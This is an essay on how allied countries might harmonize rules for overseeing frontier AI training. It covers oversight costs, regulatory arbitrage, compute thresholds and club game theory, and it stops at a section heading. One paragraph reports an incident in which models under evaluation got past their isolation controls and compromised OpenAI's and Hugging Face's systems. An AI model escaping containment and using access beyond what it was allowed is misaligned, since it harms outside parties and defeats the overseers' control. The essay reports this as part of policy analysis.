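# Allied harmonization of frontier AI training requirements

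## Training requirements and the gaps between national rules

Allied harmonization of frontier AI training requirements is a proposal for a group of friendly countries to adopt closely matching rules on how companies develop their most powerful AI models. The aim is that companies that spend money on supervising their models are not put at a disadvantage to those that don't. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Harmonization means making countries' rules similar enough that a company that meets one country's rules largely meets the others', without requiring a single world law.

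A training requirement is a legal or agreed duty on a company to monitor, test or record certain things while it trains a model. Rules on release or use apply later. For example, a law that makes a company label AI-generated video, or test a finished model before selling it to hospitals, does not cover the months of development. This matters because a regulator can see what is sold in its market, but training may happen in a data centre in another country. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly notes that a rule can target any actor from the chip manufacturer to the end user, and that each choice has limitations.

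Frontier AI development has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing software, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. As models get better at these tasks, people find it harder to tell good work from work that only looks good. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. These methods usually require extra compute, labour or time.

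### What oversight during training costs

A company can monitor a model during reinforcement learning by having another model read all of its intermediate reasoning and its commands to software tools, and pass suspicious cases to staff. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter of the model, and learning from that token takes about six more. A monitor of the same size that reads every token once adds another two, which raises the compute for this stage by about a quarter. A monitor a tenth of the size adds 2.5%, though it may also miss more. Some of this work already happens voluntarily. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how well the company oversees the actions of its own AI agents.

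Expert review is labour-intensive. If a developer pays specialists $150 an hour to check 2,000 pieces of a model's work each week, and each piece takes three hours, the review costs $900,000 a week, and training may have to wait for the answers. Scalable oversight research tries to get more review from each expert hour, for instance by having models criticise each other's work so that the expert judges only the disputed step.

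The most expensive of these examples is probably a pause in the training run while outsiders evaluate the partly trained model. A cluster of 100,000 chips that rents at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day, so two idle weeks come to about $67 million. A company can recover part of that by using the chips for other work, but it still loses the two weeks. Outside evaluation also puts trade secrets at risk, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers. Anthropic did not pause a training run for the assessment, so it is not evidence of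 what a pause would cost, but it shows why a developer might resist inspection even when inspection is free.

These sums are illustrative, and the true figures vary with the model and the method. But the sums are large enough to give a company a reason to look for a way around a rule that only one country imposes.

### How companies get around a national rule

Regulatory arbitrage means avoiding a rule by moving an activity to, or buying from, a place where the rule does not apply. The most useful general account for AI, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats regulation as a sequential game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade, and the government responds to evasion by stepping up enforcement or tolerating it. Companies that find the regime too costly can also leave the market. The four possible outcomes for any one country are therefore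 no rule, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

On this account, companies comply if evading a requirement would cost them more than obeying it, or if they fear something worse later. A company that cares only about profit complies when the cost of complying (*c*) is smaller than both the cost of evading, including any expected fine (*e*), and the profit it would lose by leaving the market (*v*). Because *v* is larger in a country with many customers, an expensive requirement in a small country may drive the product away.

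For a training requirement, *e* depends on what triggers the rule. If the trigger is the place of training, a company can avoid the rule by training in a foreign data centre while its engineers stay in the home country and work remotely. This takes chips, electricity and a secure site, but a company that already rents capacity in several countries has most of what it needs. A ballot measure that California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) summarised in January 2026 used roughly this kind of trigger. It proposed a state commission with authority over companies that do substantial AI research and development in California. If the trigger is sale in the country, moving the data centre doesn't avoid the rule, which applies wherever the model was trained.

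A sales trigger has its own weakness because the company can release elsewhere first. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Such a delay may reflect real doubt about what the law requires as much as a wish to escape it. Either way, European users wait while the company earns money in other markets, and any risk the training created already exists.

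A company can also keep a model for internal use, the case that ordinary product regulation handles worst. In July 2026, such use harmed an outside company without any product launch. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that European law required a report of this incident but may not require one for the next. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, saw deep flaws in both the laboratories' security and the structures that regulate them.

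In the remaining channel, a company complies with a rule that makes its model more expensive or delays its release, and its customers switch to a rival the rule doesn't cover. The buyers do the arbitrage, and no developer evades the rule. Stricter enforcement against the covered company makes this loss of customers worse, so this channel, more than the others, calls for a rule that also covers the rival.

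*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri and colleagues, sets out four possible outcomes: many local regimes existing side by side, negotiated harmonization, one powerful jurisdiction whose rules companies adopt everywhere (the "Brussels effect"), and a full split into separate national AI markets. It describes a trade-off between arbitrage, which grows when rules differ and companies can move, and fragmentation, which grows when each state acts alone to prevent arbitrage. Lancieri and colleagues think the costs of fragmentation could push clubs of like-minded countries towards common rules. They also forecast that states will be least willing to give up control over computing infrastructure and training data, which would make it harder for allies to agree on training requirements.

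The model is verbal and its forecasts are judgments, with no estimate of how strongly companies respond to a given cost. Many of its examples concern rules on products and data, which companies comply with by adapting what they sell. A training requirement differs in a way that favours the regulator, because a company pays for the oversight once per model, however many countries require it, as long as they all require the same thing. It also matters who does the harmonizing, since in the scholars' worst case companies write the common standard to suit themselves. OpenAI asks governments for harmonized frameworks on transparency and accountability, a request that either a strong or a weak standard could satisfy.

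### The rules of late 2026

The table sets out the main rules and positions among the countries that a club would be likely to approach.

| Jurisdiction | Whom it covers | What it demands during training | Does it reach models trained abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties where a model poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Records of training and testing; for systemic risk, also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | Yes, once the provider offers them in the EU |
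| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, risk assessments of internal use, incident reports | The place of training is no test, but the state needs jurisdiction over the company |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, on lines close to California's | A published safety framework, incident reports | Yes, if the model is deployed or operates in New York |
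| Illinois: SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Large AI companies | A risk framework and a yearly independent audit | As in California, the state needs jurisdiction over the company |
| US federal framework | Developers that volunteer | No published demand; early government access before release | Only by consent |
| UK | Developers that agree to testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) | No frontier-specific legal duty | Only by consent |
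| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperation with government policy, without fines | Through guidance only |
| Canada: voluntary code (2023) | Companies that signed | Voluntary risk assessment and testing | Only if the developer signed |

Half of these rows contain no rule that a regulator could enforce against a frontier developer over how it trains its models. The US federal row is the hardest to judge from outside. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it to the public. An ally that wanted to match its rules to the US framework would therefore have no published text to work from.

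American states' AI laws have moved closer together. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on those of California and New York, and as part of a push for the states to build a national framework in place of Congress. Illinois went further than those two states in one respect, by requiring annual independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). This is a kind of harmonization, achieved by copying and without a treaty, among governments that share a constitution, a language and most of the same companies.

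No law in the table requires any of the three examples of costly oversight: monitoring a model's reasoning throughout training, paying experts to check its work, or pausing a run for outsiders. The European Act comes closest. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and to mitigate risks that arise from their development. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act adds lighter evaluations at chosen points during training, such as when compute use reaches set amounts. But an evaluation only measures what a model can do at one moment, and companies still choose how to supervise a model while it learns.

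California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to monitor reasoning during training, for example, becomes enforceable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on developers to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the means to check the claims. If a developer promises little, there is little to enforce, and a company that expects strict enforcement has a reason to promise less.

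The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If a company had promised in its framework to pause for outside evaluation, skipping the two-week pause costed above would save it about $67 million, so the fine alone would not deter it, although bad publicity might. The EU caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, which could be enough to change its decision.

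There is a respectable case for letting developers choose their own methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, holds that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A statute that required the best monitoring technique of 2024 would by now make companies pay for an obsolete one. But the case is weak on competition. When every developer writes its own framework, careful developers take on costs that careless ones decline, and transparency only lets the public see this happen. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue instead that governments can constrain the development process itself in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

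California may be moving toward having the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations that the state do this and require independent safety testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. In November 2026 these were still proposals, but California had already passed two supporting statutes, one to certify independent verification organisations and one to regulate AI auditors. It is therefore setting up a system of inspection before deciding what inspectors should require.

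### Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

The clearest mismatch in the table is the compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both governments use compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

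The mismatch has practical consequences. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. California's threshold therefore appears too high to cover much of the work of a leading developer in its own state.

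That conclusion holds only if the company and the two laws count the same things. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Act also counts cumulatively, and its preamble lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training as well as pretraining.

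A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, shows how the counts differ. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10²⁵, the Californian total is 6.3 × 10²⁵. If a model of the same size generated half of the training text, at two operations per parameter per token, the European total is 0.8 × 10²⁵ higher, or 7.1 × 10²⁵. On either count, the model is well over the European threshold and well under the Californian one, so the difference in method does not matter in this case.

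The gap is real but narrower than the thresholds alone suggest, because some Californian duties apply to the company as a whole. A developer that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations and passes the revenue test must publish a framework and follow it, even if its other models fall below the threshold. Those other models are exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the report required at release. A company that never crossed the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's largest models do exceed 10²⁶. Some of the Claude models may also fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵, in which case the European presumption would not cover them either, though the European Commission can still designate such a model on other evidence of its capabilities.

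A developer also cannot avoid the European duty by moving its training to California, because the duty applies once the model is placed on the European market, wherever it was trained. A model kept off that market can escape the duty. The Act generally doesn't cover purely internal use, though this is open to argument where the internal work is essential to a service that outsiders buy. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally, but only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations count as frontier models. A company could therefore train the hypothetical model described above and use it only internally, to design its successor, without having to report on that model's training to either government.

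Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would close that gap for now. It could reopen, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations each year. The Commission can amend the European threshold, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Allies that want a common trigger will probably need to combine compute with a direct test of capability, and they will have to agree on how to run the test and where to set the threshold.

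## How a shared standard changes the incentive to comply

Even if allied governments agreed on which models a training requirement should cover, each would have a reason to let the others go first. Suppose two countries each host one frontier developer, oversight costs each developer $100 million, and overseeing either developer removes risks worth $80 million to each country, since a dangerous model can do harm across a border. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples for developers.) If both countries adopt the rule, each pays $100 million for $160 million of safety, a net gain of $60 million. If only one adopts it, that country pays $100 million for $80 million of safety, a net loss of $20 million, while the other gets $80 million of safety for nothing. Each government does better by not adopting the rule, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it. Economists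 call this a prisoners' dilemma, and it gets worse if the regulated developer's customers switch to the unregulated one.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

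A club tries to solve the dilemma by making compliance a condition of something its members can withhold, usually access to their markets. This works only if developers would rather follow the rule than lose the market, and governments would rather join than stay out.

### When a developer complies

Let *s* be the share of its profit that a developer earns in the club's markets, *k* the cost of complying as a fraction of its total profit, and *d* the probability that the club detects a breach and shuts the developer out. Set total profit at 1. A developer that complies keeps 1 − *k*. A developer that cheats keeps everything if nobody notices and loses *s* if the club catches it, so on average it keeps 1 − *ds*. It complies when

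*k* < *d* × *s*.

Suppose compliance costs a developer 8% of its profit (*k*) and the club catches half of all breaches (*d*). If the club accounts for 10% of the developer's profit, cheating costs 5% on average, so the developer cheats. If the club accounts for 60%, cheating costs 30%, so the developer complies. Complying becomes the better choice once the club's share of profit exceeds *k*/*d*, or 16%.

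So far we have assumed that the developer loses nothing outside the club by complying. In practice, rivals that skip the oversight may release sooner or charge less there. Suppose they take 20% of what the developer would otherwise earn there.

| | Small club | Large club |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit earned in the club (*s*) | 10% | 60% |
| Expected loss from cheating (*d* × *s*) | 5% | 30% |
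| Cost of oversight (*k*) | 8% | 8% |
| Profit lost to rivals outside the club | 18% | 8% |
| Total cost of complying | 26% | 16% |
| Does the developer comply? | No | Yes |

The developer in the large club still complies, but by a smaller margin, because the share at which it switches rises from 16% to 40%. A new member therefore helps the club in two ways. It increases what a developer would lose by cheating, and it removes a market in which careless developers can undercut careful ones.

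Even a large club won't deter cheating, though, if it rarely catches it. If the club catches only one breach in five, the expected loss from cheating in the large club falls from 30% to 12%, which is less than the 16% cost of complying. Failing to act on detected breaches has the same effect. A club whose hospitals and banks run on a developer's models might not cut the developer off even after catching a breach. If members excluded the developer in only half of the cases they detected, *d* would fall from 50% to 25%, the expected loss would be 15%, and the developer would cheat.

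The sum also leaves out what a developer could gain by cheating inside the club. A developer that secretly skips a two-month review can reach the club's customers before its honest competitors, so the temptation to cheat is probably larger than the inequality implies. Fines, criminal liability and bad publicity reduce that temptation.

### One training run for many markets

The size of the club matters so much for training rules because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. But it can obey a rule on use one country at a time, for instance by labelling generated video there or switching off a feature. Such a rule reduces only the profit earned in the club, so its cost is *k* × *s* instead of *k*. The developer then complies when *ks* < *ds*, which simplifies to *k* < *d*. By this reckoning, a small country can enforce a rule on use about as well as a large one, provided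 it detects breaches equally well.

The cost of a training requirement doesn't shrink in this way. If a small market demands that a second model read all the reasoning of the first during reinforcement learning, the developer pays for all of that monitoring or none of it. A company that earns 10% of its profit in that market has to weigh the full cost against that 10%. Once it has paid, the other members of a club with the same requirement get its compliance at almost no extra cost.

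The developer could try to split the model in two, selling a monitored version in the club and an unmonitored one elsewhere. Repeating all of pretraining would be very expensive, but the two versions could share pretraining and go through reinforcement learning separately. The hypothetical model from the comparison of compute thresholds used 1.5 × 10²⁵ of its 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning. A monitor of the same size would add about a quarter to the compute for that stage, or 6% to the total. A second, unmonitored round of reinforcement learning would add 24% to the total, and the developer would still have to pay for monitoring the version it sells in the club.

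Splitting the model into monitored and unmonitored versions therefore makes no sense as a way to save compute. It could make sense if the unmonitored version came out months earlier or performed noticeably better, since the developer would then win back customers outside the club. So a requirement that costs money is harder to avoid this way than one that delays release. A requirement on pretraining is harder still to avoid, because the two versions could not share any expensive part of training.

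### The Brussels effect and where it stops

If a developer trains only one model, a single large market might be able to set the rule for everyone. This is the Brussels effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named after the seat of the EU's institutions. Exporters to Europe find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make separate products, so the rules spread without a treaty. Bradford's conditions for the effect include production that is difficult to divide, a large market, and a regulator able to enforce its rules. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

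USB-C was an easy case because changing the socket did not delay the phone and barely raised its cost, so Apple gave rivals in other markets no advantage. In the worked example, if complying loses a developer no business elsewhere, the regulated market must account for 16% of its profit to secure compliance. If unregulated rivals can take a fifth of the developer's outside business, that threshold rises to 40%. A market that accounts for 25% of profit is therefore large enough in the first case but too small in the second. The Brussels effect should be strong for training requirements that are cheap and quick to meet, and weak for those that delay a release.

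It also fails when a company has an alternative to complying. Lancieri and colleagues point to Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than accept its censorship rules. They add that the effect works only if other countries don't push back strongly, and they cite the January 2025 US executive order rescinding earlier AI safety measures as a move in the opposite direction. They concluded in 2025 that European AI rules were unlikely to spread this way in the short to medium term. That forecast covers the whole AI Act, much of which concerns uses that companies can adapt country by country, so it may be too pessimistic about the Act's rules on training.

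Governments outside the large market have mixed feelings about being regulated from abroad. They get some of the safety without passing a law, but they have no vote on the rule and no inspectors of their own. A club offers them a vote and inspectors if they agree to enforce the rule.

### Why governments stay out

The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental agreements on the fact that no court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty. A treaty is usually called self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled such treaties in two ways. In one model, countries settle the membership and the terms together. In the other, they play the same game repeatedly and can threaten only punishments that they wouldn't later prefer to bargain away.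 In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets out the arithmetic behind this pessimism for a tax or other price on carbon emissions. A country acting alone counts only the harm to itself, so if ten equal countries share the damage, each sets its carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for all of them. Two countries that cooperate also count each other's damage and double the price. Each additional member pushes the agreed price further above what any country would choose alone, while a country that leaves still benefits from most of the others' cuts. With identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten countries end up in five pairs, and the average price reaches a fifth of the best level.

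Frontier AI is in one way a more promising case than carbon, because every country emits carbon but only a few host companies that can train a frontier model. Even a group of two or three countries could therefore cover much of frontier training. But the group would need more members to make its market large enough for exclusion to hurt.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation (countries join) and compliance (members do what they promised). He thought trade restrictions might do both, and so hold a larger group together, but warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The distinction matters for AI because a government could join a club and then inspect its own developers lazily, which a penalty on non-parties would not address.

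### Tipping points and minimum participation

Trade penalties can turn the prisoners' dilemma into a game in which a country wants to join an agreement if enough others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) worked this out with a small example in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, then tested it on students.

Five players each decide whether to contribute to a common good. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 5 tokens. Each contribution gives 2 tokens to every player, including the one who made it. Holding back therefore always pays 3 tokens more, even though each player gets 10 if all contribute and 5 if nobody does. Now add trade. Free trade with each partner is worth 3 tokens. Contributors trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else, and the outsiders retaliate. The payoffs become:

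| Number of other players who join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Tokens from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A player does better by staying out if two others have joined (15 versus 12), but by joining if three others have (17 versus 14). Everyone joining and no one joining are both stable outcomes, and if no one has joined, no player has a reason to go first.

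The tipping point equals half the number of other countries, plus the gain from free riding divided by twice the gain from free trade with one partner. Here that is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5. If free trade is worth only 1 token per partner, the tipping point rises to 2 + 3/2, or 3.5, and a player needs all four of the others to join first. Because the second term is always positive, the tipping point with retaliation is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks the others are as likely to join as not will therefore see staying out as safer. If the gain from free riding is larger than the total gain from free trade with all the other countries, there is no tipping point and the original dilemma returns.

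Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have signed for the rest to want to follow. This makes it safe to sign early, because a country has no obligations until the threshold is met, and by then it is better off as a member. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the agreements on the ozone layer (the Montreal Protocol) and on oil pollution from ships had a similar design.

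An experiment tested the clause with 600 students in Germany, who played in groups of five for small cash payments. In some groups, a single vote was enough to bring in the linked game, and every player could then still choose whether to contribute. Under the clause, the linked game began only if the number of votes reached the tipping point, and those who had voted for it had to contribute. When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried linkage under each rule. Fifteen of the 19 succeeded where one vote was enough, and almost all did under the clause. The difference was larger when trade was worth little. All 20 groups tried linkage where one vote was enough, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the clause, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded.

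Some of that success was built in, since the clause bound the players who voted for it. The trade-off is still informative. Groups were slower to attempt linkage under the clause, but it worked more often when they did. Five students with identical payoffs differ a lot from governments of very different sizes, so I put more weight on the logic of the clause than on the percentages.

An AI club could also include a clause that delays the training requirement until the signatories' share of the market for frontier models passes a threshold, instead of waiting for a set number of countries to join. In the developer example, complying becomes profitable once members account for 40% of a developer's profit, and the clause could use a similar level. No member's companies would then bear the cost while the club was still too small to protect them.

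### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, included a trade penalty in a numerical model of the world economy. In the model, members of a club agree on a minimum carbon price, which they can reach however they like, and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on the carbon in the goods, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus argues that duties on carbon content alone do little to bring countries in, because so much of a country's emissions comes from producing things it doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

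The model has 15 regions, which are either single countries, such as China and Japan, or groups of countries, such as the EU. Nordhaus ran it with every combination of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%, which makes 44 versions of the club. In each version, he looked for a stable membership, meaning that no group of regions could do better for itself by joining or leaving.

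| Carbon price per ton | What happened |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joined |
| $12.50 or $25 | All regions joined at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | The club achieved over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | Some regions stayed out even at 10% |

His example of the United States shows how a tariff can change a government's incentive to join. If the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside when there is no tariff, because joining raises its costs by far more than it reduces climate damage at home. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. The whole change comes from trade, since the United States would lose $15.6 billion to members' tariffs if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion by charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders if it joined.

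That last figure warrants caution because Nordhaus assumes that large economies profit from small tariffs, which push down the prices foreign sellers receive, and that the targeted countries don't retaliate. If retaliation only cancelled the $36.7 billion gain, the benefit of joining would shrink to $7.4 billion. Real retaliation would reduce it further because it would also hurt the members' exporters. Nordhaus avoids this problem by assuming that governments first amend international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this the critical assumption and think a promise not to retaliate lacks credibility, since fear of retaliation is what keeps countries from raising tariffs. They also point out that Nordhaus found his memberships with a computer search, which cannot show whether real governments would coordinate on the good outcome or get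 stuck at the bad one.

Other assumptions affect how a club would run more than whether one is possible. Nordhaus assumes that each government makes one decision, cares only about national income, and neither pays nor receives money for joining. He also assumes that members keep their promises, so *d* in the developer example is 1. A carbon price is also a single number, which makes it easy to negotiate and fairly easy to check. A training requirement, by contrast, might cover monitoring, expert review, security and record-keeping, and each country could bargain for the mix that suits its own companies. Nordhaus calls the club an idealised blueprint and warns that its benefits must justify the danger to the trading system.

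The result for the $100 price may be the most useful for AI. At medium tariffs, a club that asked for $100 achieved a lower global average carbon price than one that asked for $50, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. A stricter standard raises the cost of joining without raising the cost of staying out. Likewise, a stricter requirement for developers raises *k* without changing *d* × *s*. Members that want more oversight in total may do better to start with a moderate requirement and tighten it as the club grows.

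### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic recently slowed down without any shared rule. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his announcement, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news on 30 November.

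Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Leaving the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier estimate idle for that long would cost about $200 million, but Anthropic could use its chips for other work in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have turned to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The six weeks could therefore set Anthropic back by anything from a little to a great deal, and the announcement alone isn't enough to tell how much.

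In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason a company might do this even if the inequality is right. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract good recruits and sometimes customers, and other companies copy the practices to keep up. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In the model, such benefits reduce *k*, and if *k* is already small, they might make it negative. Amodei also accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is very real, and he proposes legislation in the same essay, so he evidently doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

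Anthropic's delay of a pretraining run appears to have had little effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland notes that Anthropic delayed the run without stopping its research.

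The estimate concerns one delay at one company, so it doesn't prove that coordinated rules would achieve either 2 to 3 days or the full six weeks. A rule that held back every leading developer would stop rivals from using the gap, but if research continued everywhere, developers might still make up much of the lost time. The estimate also doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic lost, which is the number needed to test the developer model.

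Forecasters expect a longer delay from a standing rule. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The gain is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. These rules differ from Anthropic's delay in what they hold back, how often they do so, and how many companies they might bind, so the comparison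 doesn't isolate the benefit of acting together. But it suggests that a club should care more about which activity a requirement slows than about how long any one pause lasts.

How much a club can slow down without losing its lead also depends on who remains outside it. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a club's rule delayed each new generation of models by six weeks, and non-parties lost no time, four generations would use up 24 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement that includes China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he too wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On either view, an allied club can accept only a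 limited delay, so it should choose the oversight that reduces risk the most per week lost.

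## Which countries a club would need, and what they have offered

A club must be able to order a developer to change how it trains, withhold the hardware it trains on, or close a market it depends on. The United States comes closest to having all three powers. It hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so its government could directly inspect most frontier training outside China. Their main rivals are in China. Other countries have smaller developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and Britain is home to Google DeepMind.

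Several more countries control hardware. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other chipmaking equipment and many of the chemicals. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, largely to American designs, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory used with them. This leverage works slowly, because a developer that can't buy new chips still has its existing data centres, and a halt in sales of lithography machines may take years to reduce the supply of chips.

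Economic output is a rough guide to the size of each market. The International Monetary Fund estimates that in 2025 the United States produced about $31 trillion, the EU about $21 trillion, and Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia about $14 trillion combined. The leading American developers mostly don't sell their models in China, and the world outside China produced about $98 trillion. If an American developer's profit were proportional to output, it would earn 32% at home and 36% in the EU and the other five countries combined. The 36% is probably too high, because American customers tend to buy new software early.

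### Three possible clubs

| | Led by the US | Without the US | Including the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in this comparison | US, EU, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea, Australia | The same, minus the US | The first group plus China |
| Developers that members could inspect at home | Nearly all outside China | A few smaller ones, and part of Google's | Nearly all |
| Share of an American developer's profit | About 67% | About 36% | About 67%, plus any new sales in China |
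| Main weakness | Chinese rivals lose no time | Developers may launch late or stay away | Rivals must inspect each other |

The developer example from the previous section shows how these shares affect the choice to comply. In that example, oversight costs 8% of profit, the club catches half of all breaches, and unregulated rivals take a fifth of what the developer would otherwise earn outside the club. If the United States stayed out, the developer would lose about 21% of its profit by complying and 18% on average by cheating, so it would have a slight incentive to cheat. If the United States joined, the developer would lose about 15% by complying and 34% by cheating, so it would comply.

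The smaller club could enforce a requirement much more easily if complying costs money but doesn't drive away customers. Complying then costs 8%, compared with an expected loss of 18% from not complying. Europe and its partners could therefore probably enforce a rule that a second model must monitor the first one's reasoning, but they would struggle to enforce a long pause in training without American help.

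China's membership would add few customers for American developers, but it would remove the rivals best placed to take business from them. If no unregulated rival remained, the club would need to control only 16% of a developer's profit instead of 40%, and it could accept longer delays. However, members would have to verify training runs in China, to which the United States restricts chip sales, and China would have to allow the verification.

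### Two declarations and their signatories

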